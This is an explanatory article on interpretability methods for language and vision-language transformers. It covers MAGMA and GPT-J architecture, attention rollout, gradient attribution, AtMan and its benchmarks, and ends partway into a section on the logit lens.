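# Interpretability tools for large language and multimodal transformers

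## How MAGMA and GPT-style models work, and what there is to explain

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Transformers, the type of network behind GPT and most other large language models, need these tools because nobody writes their rules by hand. Instead, training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well. Developers can inspect every number in the trained network and still be unable to explain why it gave one answer rather than another.

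Language models take in text and produce text. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes in images. The company Aleph Alpha and Heidelberg University published MAGMA, an early VLM, in December 2021 (Microsoft's Magma of 2025 is a different model). MAGMA is old by the standards of the field but good for learning how VLMs are built, because its developers joined two existing networks with a small amount of new machinery, and it's fairly easy to tell where each part came from.

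### From text to a prediction

A GPT-style transformer takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce a sentence, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Inside the model, each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. This vector is the token's embedding. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, the latter usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this stack in a way that suits interpretability. No block replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back on. At every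 token position there is therefore a running sum, the residual stream:

x = embedding + output of block 1 + output of block 2 + ...

The hidden state at a given position and layer is the value of this sum at that position after that layer. Earlier blocks can affect later ones only through the residual stream, which does no computing of its own.

Attention blocks move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and the output of a head takes three steps to compute:

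1. For every position j, the head multiplies the vector x_j by a matrix to get a value vector, v_j = W_V x_j.
2. For the receiving position i, it takes a weighted average of these, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
3. It multiplies the average by an output matrix, W_O r_i, and adds the product to the residual stream at position i.

The weights A_ij are the attention pattern. They are positive and sum to 1 for each receiving position i. The model computes them by comparing the vectors at i and j using two further matrices, W_Q and W_K. In a GPT-style model, position i can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing where to take information from (W_Q and W_K) is separate from choosing what to move (W_V and W_O), a distinction that matters a lot for interpreting attention maps.

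The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is an MLP neuron. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had little success understanding these blocks. They analysed toy models of at most two layers with the MLPs left out, and called the omission a major weakness of their work.

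After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final hidden state into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. In a transformer with no layers, the logits are just W_U times the embedding of the current token, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". The blocks are needed to learn anything more complex than these token pairs.

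The additive structure makes the model easier to interpret. The last hidden state is a sum, and multiplication by W_U distributes over sums, so one can split a logit into a contribution from each block (leaving aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the arithmetic). But there is no reason to expect any single number in a hidden state to mean something by itself, because one could rotate the whole space and every matrix to match, and the model would behave exactly as before.

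MLP neurons also have to share the residual stream's limited number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### GPT-3 and its open stand-in

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers. OpenAI let customers send it text and get text back, but never released the weights. Without the weights, outsiders can't look at a hidden state or switch off an attention head, so outside researchers turned to models that anyone could download.

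One of these was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Wang and Komatsuzaki's *GPT-J 6B* (2021) gives its dimensions: 28 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers, 16 attention heads per layer, 16,384 MLP neurons per layer and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. That makes 448 heads and 458,752 neurons in total. Unlike the textbook design, GPT-J computes a layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel. The MLP therefore can't use information that the heads in the same layer have just moved, which only becomes available in the next layer.

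On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Wang and Komatsuzaki report 69.7% accuracy for GPT-J, 70.3% for a GPT-3 of nearly the same size and 76.2% for the full GPT-3. They warn that differences in test set-up may make the figures not directly comparable. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that GPT-J is a reasonable proxy for a small GPT-3 but a poorer one for the full GPT-3, which was the model people were using.

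Open models have since grown much larger. A leaderboard in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Size is now at least as big an obstacle as secrecy for researchers who work on open models.

### One image through MAGMA

A transformer's layers can process any sequence of vectors of the right width, whether or not the vectors come from words. *MAGMA* (Eichenberg, Black and colleagues, 2021) uses this by turning an image into vectors that GPT-J can process as though they were embedded text.

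The image first goes through a vision encoder. MAGMA uses a convolutional network called RN50x16, the image encoder from a version of CLIP, which is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Just before its final pooling step, the encoder produces a 12 by 12 grid of vectors, each with 3,072 numbers. MAGMA flattens the grid into a row of 144 vectors, multiplies each by the same learned matrix to bring it to GPT-J's width of 4,096, and normalises the results to get the visual tokens. Eichenberg and colleagues also tried an MLP and a small transformer in place of this linear map, and found no improvement.

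A visual token has a rough location in the image because it comes from one cell of the grid. The convolutional network mixes neighbouring regions, so the vector for one cell also carries information about its surroundings. Unlike a word embedding, a visual token corresponds to no entry in the vocabulary, so nobody can look up what it represents.

Eichenberg, Black and colleagues include a small example in MAGMA's public code. The input is an image of a Thomas Cole painting followed by the text "Describe the painting:". Preprocessing turns this into 149 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, with 144 for the image and five for the text. The text has only three words and a colon, so the tokenizer presumably split a word. The model outputs "A cabin on a lake".

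The model predicts the first word of that answer from the logits at position 149, the end of the text prompt. The visual tokens occupy the first 144 positions, so if the painting influenced the answer, attention heads somewhere in the 28 layers must have carried information from those positions to position 149, either directly or through the positions in between. The model computes 4,172 hidden states across those layers before it produces that word.

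GPT-J had only ever processed text, and Eichenberg and colleagues left its weights frozen, meaning that training never changed them. To let the language model adjust to images anyway, they inserted small extra modules called adapters. For an incoming vector h, an adapter computes

A(h) = h + λ W_up φ(W_down h)

W_down shortens the vector, the function φ (here ReLU) sets negative entries to zero, and W_up expands the result back to full width. The factor λ, either learned or fixed at 1, scales this result, and the adapter adds the scaled result to the original vector. The final MAGMA model has one adapter after every attention block and one after every MLP block. The shortened vector, or bottleneck, has 512 entries, an eighth of the full width. The 56 adapters have about 235 million weights in total, roughly 4% of GPT-J's size.

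If B is the original block, the adapted block should output B(h) plus the correction computed from B(h). The paper's formula for this arrangement adds B(h) a second time, which looks like a notation error. Under that formula, an adapter with a correction of zero would double the block's output.

Training changed three parts of MAGMA: the vision encoder, the linear map and the adapters. The encoder moved only cautiously, with a learning rate 400 times lower than that of the other two. The objective was ordinary captioning. For an image x with caption tokens t_1 to t_m, training minimised

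L = −Σ_i log p(t_i | x, t_1, ..., t_(i−1))

which rewards the model for giving a high probability to each caption token in light of the image and the caption so far.

Training MAGMA leaves GPT-J's weights unchanged, so removing the adapters restores the original language model. With the adapters in place, MAGMA's hidden states differ from GPT-J's from the first layer onwards, even when the input has no image. A finding about GPT-J may therefore suggest what happens in MAGMA, but it doesn't establish it.

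Eichenberg and colleagues trained several variants of the model, with and without adapters, and compared them on VQA, a benchmark of questions about images. Without adapters the model answered 36.4% correctly, and with adapters on both kinds of block it answered 36.6%. The difference was larger when the prompt included four worked examples, with scores of 41.8% without adapters and 45.2% with them. They also reported that giving more of the adapter weights to the MLP blocks helped on questions that need outside knowledge, and they read this as support for the idea that MLP blocks store facts. The evidence for this is thin, because on OKVQA, the benchmark for such questions, that variant scored 23.2% with four examples, while another variant that split the weights evenly scored 23.4%.

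The released weights are still available under the permissive MIT licence, as a 13 GB file from Aleph Alpha's *magma-research* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

### Other ways of joining vision to language

MAGMA's predecessor was Frozen, which Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues built at DeepMind and described in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021). Merullo, Castricato and colleagues simplified the method further in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) and called the result LiMBeR. Gemma 3, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), is a more recent open model, and much interpretability work on VLMs now uses similar models.

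| Model | Vision encoder | Visual tokens per image | Language model | What training on images changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | NF-ResNet-50, starting from random weights | 2 | 7 billion parameters, frozen | Encoder and linear map |
| MAGMA | CLIP RN50x16 | 144 | GPT-J, frozen | Encoder, linear map and adapters |
| LiMBeR (CLIP version) | CLIP RN50x16, frozen | 144 | GPT-J, frozen | Linear map only |
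| Gemma 3 4B | SigLIP, frozen | 256 | 34-layer Gemma | Language model |

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues had a practical reason to freeze the language model. Training it along with the encoder lowered VQA accuracy from 29.5% to 24.0%, probably because there is much less captioned-image data than plain text.

LiMBeR is the easiest of the four to interpret because its only new part is a single matrix of about 12.6 million weights between two frozen networks. The hidden states are therefore those of the original GPT-J, and each visual token is a linear transformation of the encoder's output. To find out how similar the two networks' internal concepts already were, Merullo and colleagues compared encoders trained with different amounts of language: CLIP with full captions, a ResNet with category labels, and BEIT with images alone. All three conveyed visual properties to GPT-J, such as whether an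 animal is large or small, but BEIT was much worse at conveying the animal's category, such as hippo or elephant.

They also trained their own copy of MAGMA and found that its extra trainable parts gave no consistent advantage over the linear map alone. This fits the near-tie in MAGMA's own VQA figures without worked examples. The finding suggests that, at least for CLIP, most of the translation from vision to language was already latent in the two networks before they were joined.

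Gemma 3 reverses MAGMA's arrangement. Its image encoder, SigLIP, is a relative of CLIP's and stays fixed, while the language model trains on a mix of images and text, so removing components can't recover an original text-only model. The encoder divides an 896 by 896 pixel image into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the model then averages these down to a 16 by 16 grid and projects the 256 results to the width of the language model. Each visual token represents a square 56 pixels on a side, so a tool that assigns importance to visual tokens can't distinguish regions smaller than that. Google DeepMind reports that small objects and text can vanish at this fixed resolution, and the software works around this by cropping the image and encoding the crops separately.

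Another difference is that Gemma 3's visual tokens can draw on one another in both directions, as Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, a study of the 4-billion-parameter version. In MAGMA, a visual token can't draw on later ones, so its position in the sequence affects what it can contain.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 goes further and has no vision encoder. A single matrix of 35 million weights turns raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into vectors for the language model. In MAGMA, much of the work of recognising a lake happens inside CLIP, before the language model starts. In this version of Gemma 4, the layers that produce the words also have to do all of this recognition, so there is more inside them to explain.

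### What there is to explain

A researcher studying the earlier answer "A cabin on a lake" might ask which parts of the input it depended on, what a given hidden state represents, or which heads, neurons or adapters caused the model to output "lake". Most interpretability tools address one of these questions, and an answer to one often doesn't answer the others well.

A multimodal model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained a version of Frozen with every image blacked out, and it answered 26.2% of VQA questions correctly, against 29.5% for the version that got real images. It could do this because questions often contain clues to their answers, and language models are good at guessing from them.

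Merullo and colleagues describe a related problem called LM runoff. If a model has picked up "beach" from an image, it may then mention someone building a sandcastle because the two often appear together in text. If the photograph does contain a sandcastle, the caption will be correct even though the model got that detail from word associations and not from the image.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the image. When Eichenberg and colleagues put "A picture of" before MAGMA's captions, its score on a standard captioning benchmark rose from 7.5 to 57.1. Attribution methods such as AtMan are meant to separate the influence of the prompt from that of the image for a single answer. An attribution is a number that estimates how much an input token or an internal part of the model contributed to an output.

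All such claims rest on either correlational evidence, which comes from watching the model run, or causal evidence, which comes from an intervention, where researchers change something and run the model again. Yang and colleagues class attention analysis and probing as correlational. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as the presence of water, from the model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but the model might not use it.

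Attention maps have a similar weakness. Suppose a head at position 149 gives 80% of its attention to a visual token from the lake. We then know where the head takes its information from, but the value vector it moves could be close to zero or concern the colour of the paint, or a later block could cancel it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons do remove information from the residual stream.

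The simplest intervention is ablation: remove one part of the model, most simply by setting its output to zero, and see what changes. For the logit of "lake", the effect of a part is

effect = logit in the normal run − logit in the run without the part

In an invented example, the logit might be 14.2 normally and 11.0 with one head removed, an effect of 3.2. If multiplying the head's own output by W_U gives a direct contribution of only 1.0, the other 2.2 came through later blocks, whose outputs changed because removing the head changed their input. Observing only the normal run would have missed this indirect effect.

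Machine learning papers also use "ablation" to mean training a new model without some component and comparing scores. The MAGMA paper's comparison of adapter variants is of this type, and so, in effect, is the blacked-out version of Frozen. Such an experiment shows what a model can learn to do without the component, but not how much an existing model relies on it, because the new model may have learned another way to do the task during training. To learn whether Frozen used the image to answer a particular question, a researcher would have to black out the image and run that question again on the original trained model.

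Interventions on a finished model also need care. Deleting all 56 adapters from MAGMA is a valid ablation, but the result is already known to be GPT-J and doesn't show which adapter did what. Removing a single part can show that the output depends on it, but not what it represents. Setting a part's output to zero may also give it a value it never produces in normal use. The later layers then receive a hidden state unlike anything in training, and the model's output may change for that reason alone.

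## Finding which words or image patches drove an output

For MAGMA's answer "A cabin on a lake", an attribution method that scores every input token would produce 144 scores for the painting and five for the text prompt. Software can draw the painting's scores over it as a heat map. Some methods take the scores from attention weights, some compute them from gradients, and some alter a token and measure how the output changes. These methods can produce quite different maps for the same answer.

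### Attention maps and rollout

The model already computes its attention weights A_ij, so mapping them takes no extra computation. But GPT-J's 448 heads each have their own map, and averaging the maps can hide a single head that matters. Heads in the upper layers also attend to hidden states that mix information from several tokens, so a head in layer 20 that attends to position 7 may be using information that came from position 3.

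In 2020 Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout to deal with this mixing. It traces attention back through the layers to the input:

1. In each layer, average the attention patterns of all heads into one matrix A.
2. Mix A equally with the identity matrix, Ā = ½A + ½I. The identity matrix accounts for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward.
3. Multiply the matrices of all L layers, R = Ā_L ... Ā_2 Ā_1.

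R_ij is then the estimated share of input token j in the final hidden state at position i. Suppose a two-layer model has two input tokens, and the second position gives the first token 60% of its attention in layer 1 and 20% in layer 2. Mixing with the identity matrix halves these to 30% and 10%. The first token's share at the second position is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

This calculation treats the network as if it only averaged vectors, leaving out the value vectors, the output matrices and the MLP blocks. The equal mix with the identity matrix is also an assumption, and the result is the same whichever output word one wants to explain. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) tried to address this last problem on MAGMA by appending the target word to the prompt and using only the attention from its position. Most of the attention then fell on the last two image patches, possibly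 because positions cannot attend to later ones.

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer. The weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and the researchers could often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that attention weights can't faithfully explain a prediction if contradictory weights fit the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the rest of the network learns together with its attention weights, so swapping in other weights afterwards is an unfair test. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

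Both sides have a point, but neither tested a transformer with hundreds of heads. Attention weights also don't show what information each head moves, so an attention map is best treated as a hint about where to intervene.

People who study vision-language models still use attention maps this way. *ACT Now* (2026) cites work that identified heads that focus on the image or link words to precise locations in it. It criticises most such studies for characterising a head by one fixed spatial pattern, although the pattern can change as the model generates text. Its own method separates heads that keep attending to the same visual content from heads whose attention shifts as the text grows.

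### Gradient methods

A gradient measures how quickly the target's logit y would change if one nudged a number in the input. The simplest attribution built on it is input times gradient. For a token whose embedding x_i has entries x_ik, the score is

score_i = Σ_k x_ik · ∂y/∂x_ik

This is exact if y is a weighted sum of its inputs, but networks contain functions that flatten out. For example, if y = min(x, 1) and x = 2, a small change to x doesn't change y, so the gradient and the score are both zero. Yet setting x to 0 would lower y from 1 to 0.

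Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, fixes this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline input x′ to the real one:

score_i = Σ_k (x_ik − x′_ik) · average of ∂y/∂x_ik along the path

In the example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in y. In general, the scores add up to y(x) − y(x′). The method needs a backward pass for every step along the path, and the user has to choose the baseline. A black image is a common choice for pictures, but there is no obvious neutral word for text. The intermediate points on the path are also inputs that were not in the training data.

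Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf combined gradients with attention in two papers in 2021. The simpler version of Chefer's method resembles rollout:

1. Run the model, then compute the gradient of the target's logit with respect to every attention weight.
2. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads of each layer to get Ā.
3. Start with R equal to the identity matrix and update it layer by layer, R ← R + ĀR.

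An attention weight of 0.8 with a gradient of 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 2 contributes 0.4, because the output is more sensitive to the smaller weight. Unlike rollout, this method gives a different map for each target word. But dropping the negative products hides any token that lowered the target's score. The other version replaces the raw attention weights with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing a layer's output among its inputs.

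In *LVLM-Interpret*, Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) adapted Chefer's method to LLaVA, a widely used open VLM. They showed the 7-billion-parameter version a photograph of a garbage truck and asked about its door with two different phrasings. It answered yes to both, saying the door was open in one case and closed in the other. The relevance scores for "open" and "closed" were higher for the text than for the image. In a second case, they edited the colour of a man's shirt in the picture. LLaVA's answer changed to match, and the relevance scores were higher for the image.

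Both cases are hand-picked, and in the first, the contradictory answers already show that the wording determined the answer. The scores are consistent with that behavioural test, which is encouraging, but they add little to it. The tool also searches for a minimal set of image tokens that would change an answer if masked. It infers this set from attention values in the last layer alone, so the result is a prediction that still needs a masking experiment.

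All gradient methods need a lot of memory. The derivative at each layer depends on values the layer computed in the forward pass, so the software has to keep them until the backward pass has used them. In an ordinary run without a backward pass, it can discard a layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has its input. For a 1,024-token prompt, GPT-J's attention patterns alone contain 28 × 16 × 1,024², or about 470 million, numbers, and Chefer's method also needs a gradient for each of them. Doubling the prompt length quadruples the number of attention values and gradients.

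### How AtMan works

AtMan, short for attention manipulation, reduces the attention given to one token throughout the network and measures how much less likely the target becomes. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, several of them at Aleph Alpha, designed it to work without a backward pass so that it could run on models that already take up most of a GPU's memory.

Before the softmax, attention weights are plain scores, which the model computes as H = QKᵀ/√d_h from its query and key vectors (d_h is their length). Column i of H holds the scores that all positions give to token i. AtMan works as follows:

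1. Run the model normally and record the target's cross-entropy, L = −log p(target). If the target has several tokens, take the average.
2. Multiply column i of H by (1 − f) in every head of every layer, and run the model again to get L_i.
3. Record the difference, E_i = L_i − L.
4. Repeat for every token.

With the published setting, f = 0.9, a suppressed token keeps a tenth of its score. A positive E_i suggests that the token made the target more likely, and a negative E_i suggests that it made the target less likely.

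The paper's worked example uses the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", with "fries" as the target. With no words suppressed, the cross-entropy is 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. Suppressing "burgers" raises the cross-entropy to 14.2. In the first version of the paper, Deb, Deiseroth and colleagues (2023) also give the values for the other five words, which range from 0.89 to 2.29. So E is about 12.5 for "burgers" and between −0.8 and 0.6 for the other words.

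The ranking makes sense, but 14.2 is surprisingly high. It corresponds to a probability below one in a million, while picking a token at random from GPT-J's vocabulary would produce "fries" about once in 50,000 tries. A person who couldn't make out the word "burgers" would still know that Ben was eating something and could reasonably guess fries. This suggests that the suppression did more than hide a word, perhaps by pushing the model into an unusual state.

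Negative scores can also be informative. Aleph Alpha built AtMan into its commercial software, and its documentation gives the example "I am French. My favourite food is", which the model completed with "cheese". Aleph Alpha reports a score of 1.214 for "French", the highest of any word. When the prompt began "I am French and a programmer", the completion became "pizza" and "French" scored −1.025. According to Aleph Alpha's *Explainability*, the word "French" made "pizza" less likely. If these scores are natural logarithms, suppressing "French" made "cheese" 3.4 times less likely and "pizza" 2.8 times more likely.

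A negative f amplifies a token instead of suppressing it. In one example, the model was given a prompt about Lucas, who likes soccer and math, and had to complete what he had been working on. It originally continued with a degree in computer science. Amplifying "soccer" changed the continuation to the soccer field, and amplifying "math" changed it to math and science.

Images need an extra step, because neighbouring patches often contain much the same information. If a panda covers 40 patches and AtMan suppresses one, the other 39 still give the panda away and the score is close to zero. AtMan therefore also suppresses tokens that resemble token i. It compares the visual tokens as they enter the language model by their cosine similarity s, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The multiplier for each token is

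1 − f·s if s is at least 0.7, and 1 otherwise

A patch with similarity 0.8 to the chosen one would keep 28% of its score, and one with similarity 0.6 would keep all of it. Deiseroth and colleagues found that grouping similar patches this way clearly improved the image results. Without it, AtMan often marked a patch at the edge of the picture. Removing tokens worked worse than lowering their scores, and restricting the manipulation to a single layer also worked worse.

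### When suppression becomes amplification

Multiplying a score by 0.1 moves it towards zero, so a token with a positive score loses attention, as intended, but a token with a negative score gains attention.

In a made-up example, three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and −1, which softmax turns into weights of about 70%, 26% and 4%. Scaling the first score to 0.2 lowers its weight from 70% to 28%. Scaling the third to −0.1 instead raises its weight from 4% to 8%, so the token that AtMan was supposed to suppress gets about twice as much attention. If every score in a row is negative, suppressing any token in that row raises its weight.

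This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so zero has no special meaning. Adding 2 to each score in the example leaves the three weights unchanged, but the third score is now 1, and scaling it lowers its weight from 4% to about 1.5%. Two heads that behave identically can therefore respond to AtMan in opposite ways.

Deiseroth and colleagues don't discuss negative attention scores, and their remark about preventing a flip of sign concerns the similarities s. In an appendix, they consider adding the logarithm of the factor to the score instead of multiplying the score by the factor, because a score of zero still attracts some attention. This would also solve the problem with signs, since adding log 0.1 divides the token's weight relative to every other token by ten, whatever the score was. In the example, the third weight would drop from 4% to 0.4%. They found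 this variant slightly better for suppressing single tokens and slightly worse when combined with the similarity rule, and kept the multiplication.

By contrast, the commercial version adds the logarithm by default, according to Aleph Alpha's *Explanation*, the reference page for this function. An alternative setting seems to subtract the lowest score in the row before multiplying, although the page prints the formula with a doubled minus sign. That would make every score zero or positive, so no token could gain attention, but the lowest-scoring token wouldn't lose any either. IBM documents a separate tool for steering attention that also adds a logarithm.

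How much this affected the published results is hard to judge. A token with a negative score often has little attention already, and an increase from 4% to 8% in some heads may not matter if the other heads respond as intended. To find out, someone would have to count the negative scores in GPT-J and MAGMA, or rerun the benchmarks with both formulas and compare individual maps. Until then, small AtMan scores deserve less trust than large ones.

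### What the benchmarks measured

Deiseroth and colleagues compared AtMan with other methods on text and images. For text, they used GPT-J and SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions, each with an answer that people had marked in a paragraph. For images, they gave MAGMA 27,871 OpenImages pictures with the prompt "This is a picture of" and checked whether the attributions for the object's name fell inside a human-drawn outline of the object.

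Their main metric is mean average precision (mAP). In most of machine learning this term refers to a ranking measure, but here it has a simpler definition. With x_i as the attribution of token i, and y_i equal to 1 inside the human label and 0 outside it,

precision = Σ_i x_i y_i / Σ_i x_i

Precision is the share of the total attribution that lands inside the label, and mAP is its average over all examples. A flat map, which gives every token the same score and so contains no information, therefore has a precision equal to the share of the input that the label covers. On OpenImages, the labels cover 56% of the picture on average. On SQuAD, the average answer has 3.4 tokens and the average paragraph has 152.7.

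| Method | SQuAD (mAP) | OpenImages (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat map (calculated from label sizes) | about 2 | about 56 |
| Attention rollout | 23.1 | 43.6 |
| Input times gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Chefer's method | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |

The SQuAD column shows that AtMan and Chefer's method both find the answer in the text far better than chance, and the one-point gap between them is too small to mean much. The OpenImages results are much less impressive than they look. AtMan beats a flat map by nine or ten points, Chefer's method beats it by only about two, and Rollout does worse than a flat map. AtMan also has the best recall in the table, at 15.7, but a flat map would score a perfect 100 under the paper's formula, so recall doesn't help distinguish a good map from a useless one.

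The comparison also favours AtMan somewhat. Deiseroth and colleagues tuned its two parameters, f and the similarity threshold, on a sample of OpenImages itself, but say they ran the competing methods as is. They also didn't work out how Chefer's method should account for MAGMA's adapters. On BLIP, a VLM without such adapters, the gap was a little smaller, with AtMan scoring 64.6 and Chefer's method 59.7.

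The claim about memory is better supported. On a GPU with 80 GB, AtMan needed about as much memory as running the model, and Chefer's method needed more than twice as much. The first version of this test somewhat overstated the memory that gradient methods need, because it ran a full backward pass, which also computes gradients for the model's weights that no attribution method uses. But the conclusion held when Deiseroth and colleagues cut the gradients to a minimum. Even input times gradient, which used the least memory of the gradient methods on a language model, needed over 50% more than running the model. Chefer's method didn't fit on the GPU with a 34-billion-parameter model, whose weights alone take up 68 GB at two bytes each.

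AtMan takes longer, though, because it needs one run of the model per token. Explaining a whole image took between one and three seconds of computing, roughly ten times as long as Chefer's method, even with 16 runs at a time. The runs don't depend on each other, so they can be spread across as many GPUs as are free. Users can also reduce the number of runs by suppressing whole sentences or larger image tiles at once. Deiseroth and colleagues split an employment contract into about 50 chunks and asked the model which country it was based on. AtMan highlighted the chunk that mentions Michigan.

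For anyone with a small budget, memory use probably matters more than running time. The code for Aleph Alpha's *AtMan* paper lists one RTX 3090, a gaming card, as enough to run AtMan on MAGMA. Chefer's method and the other gradient methods need an A100, a data-centre GPU.

### Are human annotations a fair standard?

People drew the OpenImages outlines to record where an object is, and they couldn't have recorded which pixels a model would use to name it. A good score therefore shows that a map is plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person, but is weaker evidence that the map is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes.

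A map's benchmark score can easily differ from how faithful it is to the model. Suppose MAGMA outputs "boat" mainly because the picture is full of water. A faithful map would highlight the water and score poorly. If the model recognises a panda from its face alone, a faithful map would leave out the body and lose recall. A program that outlines the most prominent object in any picture would score very well without using any information from MAGMA.

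This last possibility is a problem for AtMan's similarity rule. Grouping patches that look alike tends to produce solid, object-shaped regions, which score well against human outlines. The rule has a good justification, since redundant patches do hide each other's effects, but the benchmark can't show whether the rule's gains come from better measurement or from neater shapes.

Deiseroth and colleagues defend their choice by saying they picked datasets about obvious facts, where what a person would point to and what the model uses should mostly coincide. This is fairly convincing for SQuAD, because the marked words are the natural source for an answer about a specific paragraph (though GPT-J may have learned some of the answers in training). The argument is weaker for pictures, where the background can also help identify an object. On larger versions of MAGMA, with 13 and 30 billion parameters,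 AtMan's mAP fell to 64.8 and 63.6, even though the models' VQA scores rose from 60.0 to 62.6 and 64.2. Perhaps AtMan works slightly less well on larger models, or perhaps larger models make more use of the background, but the benchmark can't distinguish these explanations. Deiseroth and colleagues say that AtMan faithfully shows which input changes the output, even where this doesn't match what people expect.

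For harder questions, it is unclear what the correct map would be. When a model was asked "Does the man ride a horse?" about an image of a man on a bicycle, AtMan marked the man at one word of the question and the bicycle at another. In a counting task, the useful map for the answer "two" appeared at the earlier word "animals". Deiseroth and colleagues also report that maps covering image and text together work best when the answer is more than yes or no.

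A low AtMan score can show that an answer didn't come from the supplied text, but someone still has to check whether the answer is true. Aleph Alpha's documentation suggests using AtMan to detect hallucinations, or made-up answers, and counts an answer as a hallucination if the text contributed nothing to it. But the model might have known the answer already. In the test with the employment contract, one question was how many wheels a bike has. AtMan correctly found no support for "two" in the contract, although the answer was right.

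### Attribution in VLMs since 2025

More recently, Leemann (2025) questioned the use of one number per token. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* argues that many explanation methods assume tokens make separate contributions that add up, and that transformers don't compute this way. An attention head takes a weighted average, so adding a word changes the weight of every other word. If a sentence is one word repeated five times, and word order is ignored, the average is the same as for a single copy, whereas an additive model would count the word five times. Leemann's alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two numbers, one for how strongly it attracts attention and one for what it contributes when attended to. Leemann reports that SLALOM describes model behaviour more accurately than other simple stand-in models, or about as accurately with much less computation.

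*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) adapts attention manipulation to a different purpose, using a differentiable form of attention saliency to try to make a model's reasoning more faithful. Two of AtMan's original researchers worked on it.

For VLMs, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, use a deletion test instead of human outlines. They test the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on pictures from the captioning dataset Flickr30K. Their attribution method resembles input times gradient, but it multiplies gradients by the activations of learned features inside the MLP blocks and adds up the products for each image patch. They then remove the ten highest-scoring patches and measure how far the probability of the target word drops.

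Damianos and colleagues tested features from transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an MLP block. They report that removing the image patches these features pick out lowers the model's score for the target word more than removing the patches picked out by sparse autoencoder features. This test is better than the OpenImages benchmark because it depends on the model, so it would favor a map that pointed to the water instead of the boat if the model relied on the water. The evidence is still thin, since the main text gives example pictures but no average over the dataset. Removing patches can also produce an input unlike anything in training, a problem shared by setting internal parts to zero.

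They also ran a control, pairing questions that need no image, such as "What is 20 + 30?", with unrelated pictures. Removing the ten top-scoring patches changed almost nothing. This confirms that Gemma wasn't using the picture, but it doesn't show that the attribution method works, because removing ten random patches would presumably have changed almost nothing too. The stronger evidence is that the connections they traced from the image to the answer nearly vanished. A method that always returns a top ten does so even when no patch matters, and only the size of the scores, or a test like this one, shows this.

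## Reading hidden states as words

Input attribution scores don't show what a model's hidden states represent. One way to interpret a hidden state is to translate it into words, and every language model already uses its unembedding matrix, W_U, to do this for the last layer.

### The logit lens

In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, applied this matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers in GPT-2. For the hidden state h_ℓ after layer ℓ, this "logit lens" computes

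logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

The hidden state is a running sum, so these are the logits the model would produce if every later layer added nothing.

As a made-up example, a model with two-number hidden states and a three-word vocabulary has to continue "A cabin on a". If we leave out layer normalisation, each word's logit is the dot product of its row in W_U with the hidden state. For "lake" at layer 10, the logit is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1.

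| Word | Row of W_U | Layer 10, h = (1, 0) | Last layer, h = (1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| lake | (1, 2) | logit 1, probability 24% | logit 4, probability 82% |
| hill | (2, 0) | logit 2, probability 67% | logit 2, probability 11% |
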